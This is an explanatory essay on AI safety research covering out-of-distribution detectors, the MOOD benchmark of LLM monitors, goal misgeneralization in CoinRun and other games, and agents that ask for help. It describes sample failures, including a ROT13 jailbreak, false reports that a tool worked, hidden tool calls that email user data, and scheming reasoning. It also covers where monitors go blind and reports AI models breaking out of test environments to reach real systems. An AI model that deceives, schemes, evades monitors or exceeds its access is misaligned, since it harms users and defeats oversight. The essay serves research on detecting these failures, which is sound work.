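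A vehicle can also be inside its ODD and meet something its networks never learned. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) gives the example of a network that recognizes traffic signs in a car built for Europe. A Chinese sign is outside the ODD, while a rare European sign is inside it but may appear in too few of the training pictures. The network may also fail on a sign because the developers chose the training settings with the best overall score, when other settings would have worked better for that sign. A check against the ODD could detect that the car is in China, but only a detector built from the training data has any chance of flagging the rare European sign.

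Dario and colleagues add that engineers often use machine learning because they can't fully specify the domain, so the limits written for the whole vehicle may not match the limits of each network's training data. Hodge and colleagues treat the ODD as the entire real world at the highest level of automation, where a car could drive anywhere. No condition then falls outside the ODD, and a detector can only look for what is unfamiliar to the networks.

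### Familiar to which training?

People ask a general-purpose language model about taxes and database errors in dozens of languages, and its developers would struggle to list the conditions under which it should work.

Developers train these models in two stages. In *pretraining*, a model learns to predict the next token in an enormous collection of text. In *post-training*, which uses far less data, it learns to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. Plaut notes that pretraining data are massive and typically not public, so outside researchers can't compare an input with them. He treats uncertainty as a useful stand-in when nobody can directly measure how new an input is. He also notes that an input can be new relative to the post-training data but ordinary relative to the pretraining data.

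*Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* (Feng, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) includes a jailbreak in which the user asks how to sabotage an airliner's navigation system. The request is written in ROT13, a simple cipher that shifts each letter 13 places along the alphabet. ROT13 and articles about navigation systems are both common on the web, so neither is likely to be new relative to the pretraining data. But a model that learned to refuse such requests in plain English may not refuse the encoded one.

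Some people expect broader training to make a novelty detector unnecessary. They argue that developers can add each new failure to the training data, and that a model trained on most of what people have written should already have the relevant knowledge. Plaut's vase example is a weak reply, because such a model's pretraining covers vases. The question for language models is whether safety behaviour learned from a limited set of examples uses that wider knowledge, and researchers can test that.

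Broad training data could also make the detector uninformative. Pretraining text includes fraudsters' scripts, code full of security holes, and a great deal about weapons. A detector that uses all of this text as its reference will often score dangerous requests as familiar and will mostly flag gibberish and rare formats. A developer can avoid this problem by choosing a narrower reference, such as a set of conversations already judged safe. Dangerous requests are then unfamiliar because the developer left them out, but so is every harmless kind of conversation that the set lacks.

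### The MOOD benchmark

Feng and colleagues tested both possibilities with a benchmark called MOOD (Misalignment Out Of Distribution), which evaluates monitors that score conversations between a user and a language model. The usual monitor is a *guard model*, a classifier trained on conversations labelled safe or unsafe. Developers have trained existing guard models on so many known failures that finding a new one would be a research project in itself, and they would probably add it to the next model's training data. So Feng and colleagues trained their own guard models on a restricted dataset and tested them on failures they had kept out of it.

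The restricted set has 85,164 conversations. The user messages come from HH-RLHF, a public data set for training helpful and harmless assistants. A language model wrote the replies under instructions to aim for a given level of harm, and a second model then judged how harmful each reply was. Those judgments supplied the labels. Seven kinds of failure were left for testing:

- Jailbreaks (583 conversations), including the encoded request above.
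- Deception about missing tools (1,458). In one conversation, a function that should create a playlist returns an error, and the assistant announces that the playlist is ready.
- Hidden tool calls (1,488). Asked whether 17 is prime, the assistant also emails the user's data to somebody and doesn't mention it.
- Insecure code (1,998), which the assistant supplies in answer to an ordinary programming request.
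- Scheming (1,006). The assistant's written reasoning contains a plan to harm the user without being noticed.
- Extreme sycophancy (2,203). One reply congratulates a user who claims to have murdered thirteen people.
- Controlling replies (1,499), which subtly push users towards actions that will hurt them.

The prompts in the jailbreak, tool and code sets differ from those in training. In the other three sets, the prompts resemble the training prompts and only the assistant's final reply is unusual.

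To check whether the held-out failures had leaked into the training data, the researchers had a language model judge search samples of the data for each failure. The judge found matches in less than 3% of the guard models' training conversations for most failures, but in 7.8% for controlling replies. The researchers attribute the matches mainly to the judge's mistakes. But some of the overlap may be real, because controlling replies are also the held-out failure that the guard model caught most often.

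They set each monitor's threshold t using familiar safe conversations only, so that

P( S(x) > t ) = 1%

where S is the monitor's score and x is a safe conversation of the kind seen in training. A developer could do the same before release, because the method needs no examples of the unforeseen failure. The threshold does depend on a small sample. There are 2,160 safe test conversations, so only about 22 of them lie above it.

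The researchers then added novelty scores to the guard model's score:

S(x) = S_guard(x) + λ · S_novelty(x)

They took the largest weight λ that did not reduce recall on familiar kinds of unsafe conversation. They fitted the novelty scores to safe conversations. The scores included the perplexity of a language model fine-tuned to predict those conversations and the Mahalanobis distance from them in the guard model's final layer.

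### What the novelty scores added

The table gives recall for monitors built on Gemma 2 9B, an open model from Google with nine billion parameters.

| Test set | Guard model alone | With perplexity | With Mahalanobis distance | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar kinds of unsafe conversation | 90.8% | 91.1% | 91.3% | 91.1% |
| Jailbreaks | 46.3% | 61.1% | 64.7% | 70.0% |
| Deception about missing tools | 0.6% | 0.1% | 2.7% | 0.7% |
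| Hidden tool calls | 2.8% | 0.1% | 8.5% | 2.2% |
| Insecure code | 0.0% | 0.1% | 1.8% | 0.6% |
| Scheming | 37.1% | 45.7% | 47.7% | 51.4% |
| Extreme sycophancy | 49.9% | 58.6% | 53.8% | 59.9% |
| Controlling replies | 82.7% | 88.1% | 87.8% | 89.7% |
| Average of all eight | 38.8% | 43.1% | 44.8% | 45.7% |
| Average of the seven held-out failures | 31.3% | 36.3% | 38.1% | 39.2% |

Feng and colleagues report average recall across all eight sets, which rises from 38.8% to 45.7%. That average includes the familiar unsafe conversations, where every monitor in the table does well. Over the seven held-out failures alone, recall rises from 31.3% to 39.2%, which is lower overall but a slightly larger improvement.

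The improvement is impressive given that the scores were fitted without any examples of the failures. Recall on jailbreaks rose from 46.3% to 70.0%, which means about 138 more of the 583 conversations were caught. Recall on scheming rose by 14 points, but the assistant's reasoning spells out the schemes in this test, and a monitor would have less evidence if it didn't.

The guard model's failures also suggest that broad pretraining may not be enough. The web contains many descriptions of the security holes in the insecure-code set, and Gemma 2 9B probably trained on many of them. Yet the guard model flagged none of the 1,998 conversations. Its safety training had never connected flawed code with the label "unsafe", and whatever it had learned about such flaws in pretraining did not make up for that.

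The novelty scores barely helped with insecure code or deceptive tool calls. Perplexity is an average over the whole conversation, so a few odd words have little effect on it. If 290 tokens of a 300-token conversation have a perplexity of 5 and the other ten have a perplexity of 500, the overall perplexity is only about 5.8. In the playlist conversation, the false sentence consists of ordinary words and is strange only because of the error message before it.

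To see what the distance score was measuring, the researchers plotted the internal activations of a larger guard model, built on the 32-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's open model Qwen2.5. Familiar conversations lay mostly along a single line from safe to unsafe. Conversations with code or tool calls lay far from the line, and the distance score gave its largest relative gains on these. Recall was still only 3.2% on insecure code and 3.6% on missing tools. Feng and colleagues suggest that a network can collapse distinctions that did not matter in its training, the same problem that led the small photograph classifier in Li and colleagues' experiment to represent dogs like cats.

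A comparison of activations from before and after safety training supports the objection that broad training makes a novelty detector uninformative. When distance was computed from the pretrained model's activations, average recall over the eight sets was 40.0% at best, hardly above the guard model's 38.8%. With the guard model's own activations, it was 44.8%. Both versions used the same safe conversations as their reference, so the difference came from the network. Novelty was more informative in a network already trained to separate safe conversations from unsafe ones.

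Two other kinds of monitor did worse. An ensemble of five guard models had an average recall of 37.1%, below that of a single model, because the five gave very similar scores. An instruction-following model that graded each conversation from 0 to 100 against a set of written principles had a recall of 18.2%. Because it sometimes gave safe conversations low grades, keeping the false positive rate at 1% required a threshold so strict that most failures went undetected.

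The benefit depends on how many false alarms a developer will accept. Adding one or both novelty scores improved on the guard model by only 1 to 2 points at a false positive rate of 0.5%, but by 4 to 12 points at 2%.

### Larger models and more varied data

A developer with a larger budget might prefer simply to train a bigger guard model. For the Qwen2.5 family, average recall over the eight sets was

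| Model size | Guard model alone | With both novelty scores |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters | 29.3% | 36.7% |
| 7 billion | 32.0% | 38.8% |
| 32 billion | 36.0% | 43.5% |

The smallest model with novelty scores did slightly better than a guard model about twenty times its size. Feng and colleagues conclude from this that novelty detection should be a standard part of monitoring. Their argument is good because the extra scores take little compute compared with a model that large. The result also holds without the familiar unsafe conversations.

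The researchers also expect the upward trend with size to continue in the much larger models that companies deploy, but the evidence for this is weaker. With Google's Gemma 2 models, the combination of guard model and both scores rose from 34.8% at 2 billion parameters to 45.7% at 9 billion, then fell to 40.8% at 27 billion, where the guard model alone reached 40.4%. The researchers used the same training settings for every size and suspect that the largest model needed different ones. They may well be right, but until somebody repeats the experiment, only one of the two model families shows a steady trend.

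The benchmark also allows a direct test of the argument for broader data. The researchers added some of the held-out failures to the guard model's training set and measured recall on the rest. Some of the sets resemble each other, so recall could rise even if variety itself didn't help. Training on one kind of tool deception, for example, helps with the other. To separate the two effects, the researchers compared two arrangements. In the *union*, they trained separate guard models, each with one extra kind of failure, and counted a conversation as caught if any of the six models that had not trained on its kind flagged it. In the *all-but-one* arrangement, they trained a single guard model with all six kinds other than the one being tested. If variety itself helps, the single model should have higher recall than the union.

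For Gemma 2 9B, the single model had clearly higher recall than the union on scheming (81.6% against 58.4%) and hidden tool calls (40.7% against 23.5%). It did worse on jailbreaks (61.2% against 68.6%), and the gap was under three points on the other four sets. Results for other models were just as uneven. With Qwen2.5 32B, the single model caught 7.3% of the deceptions about missing tools and the union caught 27.8%. Feng and colleagues conclude that developers should not rely on varied data alone.

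That conclusion is fair, but their test is somewhat harsh on variety. Each of the six models in the union has its own 1% false positive rate, and a flag from any of them counts, so the union may wrongly flag up to 6% of familiar safe conversations. The single model is limited to 1%.

The absolute figures also favour broader data more than the comparison suggests. Across the seven held-out failures, the all-but-one models for Gemma 2 9B caught an average of 51.8%, while the original guard model caught 31.3%, or 39.2% with both novelty scores. Part of the advantage comes from the similarity between the two tool-deception sets, but without them broader data still leads novelty scores by 58.3% to 54.3%. A developer who can collect several new kinds of failure should probably train on them. But even the all-but-one model caught only 1.9% on insecure code, and a developer who had not thought of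 insecure code would have had no reason to look for this blind spot.

### Harmless conversations in Swahili

The 1% false positive rate applies only to safe conversations like those in the training set. To measure false alarms on unfamiliar ones, Feng and colleagues machine-translated 500 safe conversations into Swahili. The guard model alone flagged none of them, but it flagged 10.9% with perplexity added and 98.4% with Mahalanobis distance added.

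The same monitor, which combines a guard model with a distance score, caught 2.7% of the deceptions about missing tools. It was far more likely to flag a knock-knock joke in Swahili than a false report that a function had worked. The language of a conversation affects the activations much more than the truth of one sentence does, and a distance score can't distinguish which of the two matters.

The researchers say developers can reduce false alarms by checking a batch of them and then adding harmless examples to the reference data. When they added only 20 safe Swahili conversations to the reference data for the distance score, false alarms on Swahili fell from 98.4% to 7.6%, and average recall stayed at 44.8%. That such a small change worked supports their view that the false alarms are manageable.

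A few examples can probably have such a large effect because the distance calculation divides the squared gap in each direction by the reference set's variance in that direction. An all-English reference set has almost no variance in the direction that separates English from Swahili. Suppose there are 50,000 reference conversations, the variance in this direction is 1, and Swahili lies 100 units from English. The direction then contributes 100² = 10,000 to a Swahili conversation's score. Adding 20 Swahili examples raises the variance to about 1 + (20/50,000) × 100² = 5, which cuts the contribution to about 2,000.

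The repair lowers the scores of harmful conversations in Swahili just as much as those of harmless ones. MOOD contains no harmful Swahili conversations, so the steady 44.8% doesn't show whether the repair weakened the monitor for Swahili speakers. The repair also leaves a false alarm rate more than seven times the intended 1%. Someone has to repeat it for each harmless novelty, such as another language or a new file format, after users have already run into the false alarms.

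The researchers also tested a milder option with lower recall. They had an instruction-following model rate how certain it was that a conversation was acceptable, then added that rating to the guard model's score. Average recall rose only from 38.8% to 41.2%, but the combined monitor flagged just 1.1% of the Swahili conversations.

### From recall to a reviewer's workload

Recall and false positive rate don't reveal how many flags will be worth reading, because that also depends on how common the failures are. Suppose that a service handles a million conversations and 100 of them contain a failure its developers did not foresee. Suppose too that all the harmless conversations are of the familiar kind, and that the monitor has the headline figures for Gemma 2 9B with both novelty scores, 45.7% recall and 1% false positives. Then

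true flags = 0.457 × 100 ≈ 46

false flags = 0.01 × 999,900 ≈ 10,000

Only about one flag in 220 is true, and 54 failures are not flagged. At 39.2%, the average detection rate for the seven held-out failures, there would be 39 true flags. Reading all the flagged conversations would take a person about 500 hours at three minutes each.

In this example, adding the novelty scores still works better than using the guard model alone. At the same 1% false positive rate, the guard model alone catches 39 failures, again using the headline average, so the scores add seven catches without giving reviewers more to read. The guard model alone needs a 2% false positive rate, or about 20,000 false flags, to catch 44. On familiar traffic, then, the novelty scores save roughly half the review work.

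The advantage shrinks if some harmless traffic is unfamiliar. Suppose 10,000 of the million conversations are as new to the monitor as the Swahili ones were. The monitor with both scores flagged 97.8% of the Swahili conversations, so it would add about 9,800 false flags and roughly double the number of flags, while the guard model alone might add none. The advantage therefore depends heavily on how well the reference set matches actual use of the service, which developers can measure from their own traffic.

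The assumption of 100 failures matters even more. If 10,000 of the million conversations contained an unforeseen failure, the monitor would raise about 4,600 true flags and 9,900 false ones, so nearly one in three flags would be correct. A company facing widespread use of a new jailbreak would find the same monitor very useful. A low share of true flags is mainly a problem for rare failures, which include some of the most serious ones, and for agents scored at every step, because false alarms accumulate over a long task.

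A slower and more capable model could go through the 10,000 flagged conversations and pass only the suspicious ones to people. If it dismissed 99% of the false flags and kept 90% of the true ones, people would have about 140 conversations to read, and 41 of them would be real failures. The 90% is the doubtful part of that estimate, because the second model would have to recognize failures that it wasn't trained to recognize either.

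## Wrong goals in scenes that look familiar

A novelty detector is most likely to catch a problem when a strange input also makes the system fail visibly. In *goal misgeneralization*, the system instead stays competent in a new situation but pursues a goal that matched the intended one only in training. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) and *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) defined the problem and gave its first demonstrations, though people had discussed similar worries online since at least 2016.

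### A coin at the end of the level

In the simple video game CoinRun, the agent starts at the left of a level and has to jump over obstacles and dodge monsters to reach a coin, which is worth 10 points and is the only way to score. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on 100,000 automatically generated levels, always with the coin at the far right, next to a wall. According to Plaut, an agent trained this way collects the coin about 95% of the time by the end of training. When Langosco and colleagues moved the coin to random places in the level, their agent still jumped and dodged skilfully, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the right-hand end.

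Getting the coin and moving right earn the same points on every training level, so training on more levels of the same kind could not have corrected the agent.

Langosco and colleagues also tested which wrong goal the agent had learned. They made the end wall permeable, and the agent ran through it all 114 times it got there, which fits "move right" better than "go to the wall". But the agent's critic, which estimates how many points to expect from a given screen, gave its highest estimates beside the wall. Across 950 images, whether a coin was visible made no discernible difference to those estimates. Anybody who used the critic to predict the agent's next move would have expected the agent to stop at the wall.

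When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels, the agent went for the coin far more often in the test, and randomizing more levels helped further. Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment with a different training algorithm, and their agent learned to find coins anywhere in a level after training with coins scattered over only the rightmost fifth. They also made the coin invisible to the original agent, and its scores hardly changed, so it had probably been collecting coins by bumping into them. Langosco and colleagues found that their agent missed the coin less often than a blind agent would have, so it may not have ignored the coin entirely.

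The wrong goal was harder to correct in a maze game. Langosco and colleagues trained a simulated mouse to reach cheese that was always in the upper right corner, and it kept running to that corner when they moved the cheese. Placing the cheese anywhere in a small region around the corner during training helped somewhat, but the mouse still relied on location until the region was quite large.

### Competent and incompetent failures

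An agent can also fail in a new situation because its skills stop working. Langosco and colleagues give the example of a CoinRun agent that receives images with altered contrast. To tell the two kinds of failure apart, they compare two explanations of the path τ that an agent takes. One is that the agent is pursuing some goal, and the other is that it is following a fixed rule for reacting to what it sees, with no goal. Goal misgeneralization occurs when the agent earns little reward and, on average,

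p_goal(τ) > p_rule(τ)

One test of this used constructed paths in a small grid world. The path of an agent that walked to where its target used to be was about 8 million times more likely under the goal explanation than under the rule explanation. The path of an agent that wandered at random was somewhat more likely under the rule explanation. But the path of an agent that found the moved target also favored the goal explanation, by a similarly large margin. The comparison can show that an agent is pursuing a goal, but only the reward shows whether the goal is the right one, and often nobody measures reward once the agent is in use.

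Shah and colleagues took their main example from an agent that other researchers had built for a different purpose. The agent has to visit coloured spheres in an order it does not know at the start, gaining points for each correct visit and losing points for each incorrect one. In training, a partner sometimes visited the spheres in the right order, and the agent learned to follow it. Shah and colleagues then replaced the partner with an "anti-expert" that visits the spheres in a wrong order. The agent followed it and kept losing points, doing far worse than an agent acting at random, even though its past rewards were among its inputs. When they instead flipped the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map. An agent that is stuck or acting randomly would usually score 0 or 1, so competently following the wrong partner led to a worse score.

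The upside-down view is also easier for a detector, because every image looks wrong. In a simulated lunar lander, several detectors that monitor agents identify similar faults, such as corrupted observations and abrupt changes of regime, with high accuracy. They have more trouble when observations arrive late or when the lander's actions start to have different effects. All of these faults change what the lander senses or how it moves, but its learned goal still matches the intended one of landing safely. A detector could therefore pass every such test and still miss a moved coin.

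### Novelty and ambiguity

Every object in a CoinRun test level is familiar to the agent, which saw coins, walls and monsters thousands of times in training. But it has no evidence about which of two goals its designers intended.

An example from Shah and colleagues shows how little data can leave this open. A program learns Alice's taste in flights by finding weights for price, stops and night travel that explain her past bookings. She has booked twice:

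| Past list | Alice booked | She turned down |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Non-stop, night, price 7 | One stop, night, price 4; one stop, day, price 8 |
| 2 | Non-stop, night, price 8 | One stop, night, price 5; one stop, day, price 7 |

Alice's true weights are −1 for each unit of price, −5 for each stop and −3 for a night flight. But weights of +1, −5 and +2 explain both bookings equally well, and they describe somebody who enjoys paying more and flying at night. Suppose a new list offers two non-stop flights, one by day at a price of 4 and one by night at 7. Alice's weights give −4 and −10, so she wants the day flight. If the program has learned the other weights, it scores the flights 4 and 9 and books the night flight.

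The program has already seen prices of 4 and 7, day and night flights, and non-stop flights, so nothing in the new list is unfamiliar. The list is still *ambiguous*, meaning that two goals fit the training data but require different actions. Conversely, a list of flights from an airport Alice has never used would look new to a program that reads the whole page, but it is unambiguous if every set of weights that fits her bookings picks the same flight.

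If two goals called for different actions on common training inputs, training would normally have separated them, so an ambiguous input usually has to be new in some respect. CoinRun's test levels are out-of-distribution by the strict definition, since no training level had a coin in the middle. But every automatically generated level also has a layout that the agent has never seen. A detector has to treat the coin's position as more important than the arrangement of ledges and monsters, and nothing in the training images shows that it is.

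Ambiguity also affects how useful a flag is. In another maze, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials, excluding those where it had to cross the red line to reach the gem. A detector might well flag the scene because the gem is a new object, but the flag wouldn't settle whether the agent's makers cared about colour or shape, so somebody would have to tell the agent.

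### Rare evidence about the goal

Training can include evidence that separates two goals and still produce the wrong one. Shah and colleagues trained an agent to collect apples while monsters chased it. The agent could also pick up shields, which protected it and destroyed any monster that ran into it. Training episodes lasted 25 steps, and monsters were almost always present. In 200-step tests, the agent often destroyed all the monsters and then kept collecting shields it no longer needed, at the expense of apples. It had never received a reward for a shield, so its training data did distinguish collecting shields from collecting apples. Training on 100-step episodes, which included stretches without monsters, fixed the problem. The agent had changed the setting itself by destroying the monsters.

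*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) explains why a little evidence may not be enough. Let α be the share of training levels on which the two goals come apart, and L the average number of points that an agent with the wrong goal loses on such a level. Its average loss in training is

α × L

With α = 0.001 and L = 5, that is 0.005 points on CoinRun's ten-point scale, which could easily be too little to affect training. The paper proves that when α is small enough, training that only approximately maximizes average reward can end with the wrong goal, and its experiments confirm this. In one of its games, a share of 1% was enough to prevent the wrong goal from being learned.

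One proposed remedy is to judge an agent by its worst case. Regret is the number of points the agent loses compared with the best possible policy. Under *minimax regret*, developers look for the agent with the smallest regret on its own worst mixture of levels. For an agent that ignores the coin, the worst mixture consists entirely of levels where the coin is not in its usual place, so its regret is the number of points it loses on those levels, however rare they were in training. In practice, another program picks training levels on which the agent seems to have high regret. Some of these methods still produced agents with the wrong goal, but the more advanced ones were more robust.

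This is an improvement for developers whose simulator can already produce the decisive levels. If a simulator always puts the coin beside the wall, no method of choosing among its levels will help.

### Letting the agent ask

Trinh and colleagues instead let an agent ask for help. They trained one agent on the usual levels, with the coin at the end, and a second, expert agent on levels with the coin placed at random. Then they tested the first agent on 1,000 random-coin levels. At each step, it could choose its own action or ask the expert to choose the action for that step. They set no penalty for asking, because the cost of a supervisor's time varies widely between uses. They compared methods at equal *ask-for-help percentages*, the share of steps on which the agent asked.

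Five methods used the agent's confidence in its next action to decide when it should ask for help, for example when its highest action probability fell below a threshold. The researchers set each threshold from the values seen in training. All five methods beat getting no help, with no significant difference between them. But with a threshold that 20% of training steps would fall below, the agent asked for help on close to 20% of the test steps, and the same held for other percentages. Its confidence was therefore distributed much as in training and gave hardly any sign that the levels had changed.

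The agent also asked at the wrong moments. It rarely asked when it met the misplaced coin and mostly asked after it reached the right-hand wall, when the level did not end as it always had in training.

The other methods used Deep SVDD, which trains a network to map familiar inputs close to a single point and uses an input's distance from that point as its novelty score. Applied to the raw images, it barely beat the confidence methods, possibly because the coin takes up very few pixels compared with the background, the ground and the monsters. It did clearly better when applied to the agent's internal features. Neither version beat an agent that asked at random, with a fixed probability at every step. This random agent also did significantly better than all five confidence methods.

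Czempin, Trinh and colleagues (2026) followed this up in *Getting by Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From an Expert*. Plaut, who worked on both studies, reports that the mentor now plays the rest of the level after a request. The new version also added an ensemble-based detector. The main comparison was with an agent that decides at random, at the start of each level, whether to hand over.

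| | Trinh and colleagues | Czempin and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of a request | Expert chooses one action | Mentor finishes the level |
| Asking when the top action probability is low | Worse than asking at random steps | One of the two best methods |
| Asking at random steps | Roughly equal to the best detector | One of the two best methods |
| Deep SVDD | No better than asking at random steps | No better than a random choice at the start |
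| Ensemble | Not among the methods compared | No better than a random choice at the start |

The studies seem to disagree about low confidence, perhaps because a request for help has different effects across them. An agent that asks for help at the wall gains little if the expert takes one step back and the agent then runs right again, but it gains a lot if the expert takes over and fetches the coin.

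Langosco and colleagues found that the wrong goal appeared consistently across training runs from different random starting points, which makes the ensemble's failure less surprising. If an ensemble's networks have all learned to run right, their outputs will agree even as the agent runs past the coin. Plaut's own explanation is that moving a small yellow object is a subtler shift than the ones researchers developed these detectors to catch.

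None of the methods did more than moderately well. Average returns in the study run from a little over 8 to about 9.6 out of 10, so even the unaided agent collected most coins, presumably because they often lay in its path. That left fairly little room for a good detector to stand out. Results from one game also support only limited conclusions. *Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) provides a broader test, a benchmark with varied environments and simulated experts in which an agent can interact with the experts only after training.

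### What a late request costs

Asking at random steps, which Czempin and colleagues call the heuristic method, uses no information about the image at all. It works because levels that go badly last longer. If the agent asks with probability q at every step, the chance that it has asked by step t is

1 − (1 − q)^t

If q = 0.002, an agent that reaches the coin after 60 steps has an 11% chance of asking for help in that level. If it misses the coin, the level can run to the game's limit of 1,000 steps, which raises the chance to 86%. The agent therefore asks mostly in the levels where it needs help. Plaut compares this to the sensible rule of thumb that someone who has worked on a task for a while without solving it should probably ask for help.

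Plaut points out that the method depends on the wrong goal being harmless. Running to the wall only wastes time, and the coin is still there when the mentor takes over. He suggests changing the game so that the agent dies if it achieves the wrong goal. If the agent would reach a deadly wall at step 100, it has only an 18% chance of asking for help before then with q = 0.002. Raising that chance to 90% requires a q of about 0.023, but the agent then also asks for help in three quarters of the levels that it would have finished alone in 60 steps.

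The low-confidence method probably depends on the same thing, if the agent still loses confidence mainly at the wall. The coffee robot would then ask about the vase once the vase is on the floor.

These results also bear on the proofs that an agent can learn safely by asking a mentor for help. The proofs require the agent to measure exactly how similar two situations are, which Plaut calls unrealistic. The CoinRun detectors had only scores derived from images or from the agent's own network, and those scores did not pick out the change that mattered.

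### Whether the agent could see the coin

To find out how much better a method could do, Trinh and colleagues trained two "skylines" directly on the random-coin levels. A skyline is a program that decides at each step whether the first agent or the expert should act. Real developers could not build one, because they don't have the situations the system will meet. One skyline received the raw image and the other received the first agent's internal features. Both did far better than every detector, and better than the expert did in its own training environment.

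The two skylines reached their results differently. The skyline with the raw image called the expert on 11.4% of steps when the coin was present and never when it was absent. The skyline with the agent's features called the expert on 6.1% of steps with the coin present and 13.4% without it. Most of its calls came near ledges, where the coin often happened to be and where the expert's judgement about how to jump was useful.

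Trinh and colleagues suspect that the agent's internal state does not represent the coin. In training the coin was always by the wall, so an agent could do well without representing it separately. Similarly, the features of Li and colleagues' classifier did not separate dogs from cats. If Trinh and colleagues are right, any detector that relies on the agent's features would be limited, however good its scoring method.

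The evidence better supports the weaker claim that the features didn't make the coin easy to use than the stronger claim that they didn't encode it. A skyline that finds a good strategy based on ledges gains little from using faint traces of the coin. Langosco and colleagues found that a visible coin had no significant effect on the critic's estimates, which fits the stronger claim. But when they mapped which parts of the image most affected those estimates, the coin occasionally stood out along with the wall. Training a classifier to locate the coin from the agent's features would be a more direct test.

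The skyline succeeded with the raw image, so the pixels contained enough information for a detector to catch the misplaced coin in principle. But the detector would also have needed the information that coins matter, which the skyline learned from rewards on the test levels.

### Replies that target the ambiguity

Shah and colleagues suggest keeping every goal that fits the training data and asking a person when those goals lead to different choices. This is easy for Alice's flights, because a program can check all possible weights. It would find that the weights that fit rank the day flight and the night flight differently, and ask her.

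They also warn that the method may be too conservative if it requires unanimity. Suppose a list offers two identical flights at prices of 4 and 5. Some weights that fit Alice's bookings favour higher prices, so the program has to ask her whether she wants to pay less. Developers can avoid such questions by assuming beforehand that some goals are more plausible, such as a preference for lower prices, but the program's behaviour then depends heavily on those assumptions. For large neural networks, nobody can list all the goals that fit the training data. An ensemble is a small sample of them, and in CoinRun that sample apparently wasn't varied enough.

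The company Aligned AI claims to have solved CoinRun more directly. *CoinRun* (2023) describes its agent ACE (Algorithm for Concept Extrapolation), which trained on levels with the coin at the right and then continued to learn on the test levels without any reward information from them. The paper presents the result as correct goal generalization.

The result is interesting because ACE doesn't need anybody to score the agent's behaviour in the new setting, which is the most expensive requirement. But ACE has an advantage over the CoinRun detectors because it gets to practise on the test levels. Those levels can show that the coin and the right-hand end are separate things, but not which one the makers wanted, so the preference for the coin has to come from somewhere else, such as an assumption in the method about which features make likely goals. Such an assumption could suit CoinRun and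 fail in a game where the makers wanted the agent to go right.

An agent that had identified both candidate goals but couldn't choose between them could ask a person once whether the goal was the coin or the far end, and use the answer on every later level. The agents in the CoinRun experiments had to seek help again in each level, and Plaut lists learning from the mentor's demonstrations as future work.

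Developers can also train the asking itself. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026) tests language-model agents that can put questions to a person while they work on database queries or software. It scores them with Ask-F1, which combines precision P (the share of questions that were worth asking) and recall R (the share of necessary questions that the agent asked):

Ask-F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

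The researchers trained a model with a reward derived from this score. Precision and recall both improved on new tasks, along with the share of tasks completed. A model trained only on database tasks also asked better questions on software tasks, and vice versa. They take this as evidence of a general skill at detecting uncertainty that the agent can't resolve alone.

The transfer is encouraging, though both kinds of task involve writing code. A larger difference from CoinRun is that the training tasks included moments when the model needed to ask a question, so it could learn from the reward to recognize them. Ordinary CoinRun training has no such moments, because the two goals never require different actions.

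### Language models

Some people expect goal misgeneralization to matter less as systems become more capable. They argue that a good enough reasoner would notice that its training fits both "get the coin" and "go right", and would then run an experiment or ask someone. A system that can't reason this well couldn't do science or improve itself, and so would be less dangerous.

The argument is plausible for a system that aims to do what its makers intended, because such a system has a reason to resolve the ambiguity. It is weaker for a system that already has another goal. Shah and colleagues imagine an assistant that learned before the COVID-19 pandemic to book Alice's meetings in restaurants. During the pandemic, it might know that she prefers video calls and still try to talk her into lunch. In their anti-expert experiment, a simple real case, the agent received evidence of its mistake at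 every wrong sphere and carried on. Deceptive alignment, in which a system hides such a goal while people are watching, is an even harder case.

Shah and colleagues also found an example in Gopher, a 280-billion-parameter language model. They gave it ten sample dialogues in which it evaluated expressions such as x + y − 3 after asking the user for the unknown values. Every sample had exactly two unknowns. Gopher then handled expressions with one or three unknowns correctly. But when given 6 + 2, it tended to ask "What's 6?" before answering, although its instructions were to give the value once all variables were known. It behaved as if the goal was to ask at least one question. Asking for help can itself misgeneralize, which is a reason to include cases where no question is needed when training agents to ask.

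Plaut writes that, to his knowledge, researchers have shown goal misgeneralization only in video games, but this overlooks the Gopher example. He also knows of no systematic study in language models. One obstacle is that it is hard to define what their training covered. Shah and colleagues discuss a possible case where this difficulty matters. InstructGPT, an early model that OpenAI trained to be helpful, truthful and harmless, answered a question about shoplifting with detailed tips. Perhaps its training included few harmful questions, and it learned to be informative whatever the question. But OpenAI had told the people who rated its answers to put helpfulness first, so they may have rewarded answers like this one. In that case, the model learned what its training taught, and the fault lay in the instructions to the raters.

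## Dangerous situations that the system takes for ordinary ones

In CoinRun, the misplaced coin was visible on the screen. Sometimes the fact that makes an action harmful isn't in the input, or is only hinted at there. Suppose an agent has practised on copies of a company's database, and somebody then gives it the address of the live one. The tables have the same names and the records look alike, but deleting them from the live database does a great deal of damage, while deleting them from a copy does none.

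Let z be 1 if the database is live and 0 if it is a copy. The expected harm of an action a on an input x is

P(z = 1 | x) × harm(a)

A novelty score s(x) depends only on the agent's input x. If a live database and a copy of it look the same to the agent, they get the same score, and no threshold can separate them. A camera has the same problem when a sugar jar holds cleaning powder that looks like sugar. For agents that work on computers, the fact missing from x is often whether a system is real or whether anyone is watching.

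There are usually some hints. The live database might contain orders from that morning, for example. But the agent can notice a hint and still misinterpret it.

### Six runs that reached real systems

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how some of the company's Claude models mistook dangerous situations for ordinary ones. Before releasing a model, Anthropic measures its hacking ability with capture-the-flag exercises, in which the model receives a fictional scenario and has to find a piece of secret information on another machine.

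On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. Two days later Anthropic began searching its own records for similar incidents. It reviewed 141,006 runs in which a model could have obtained internet access and found six in which a model had gained unauthorized access to real systems. The affected systems belonged to three organizations.

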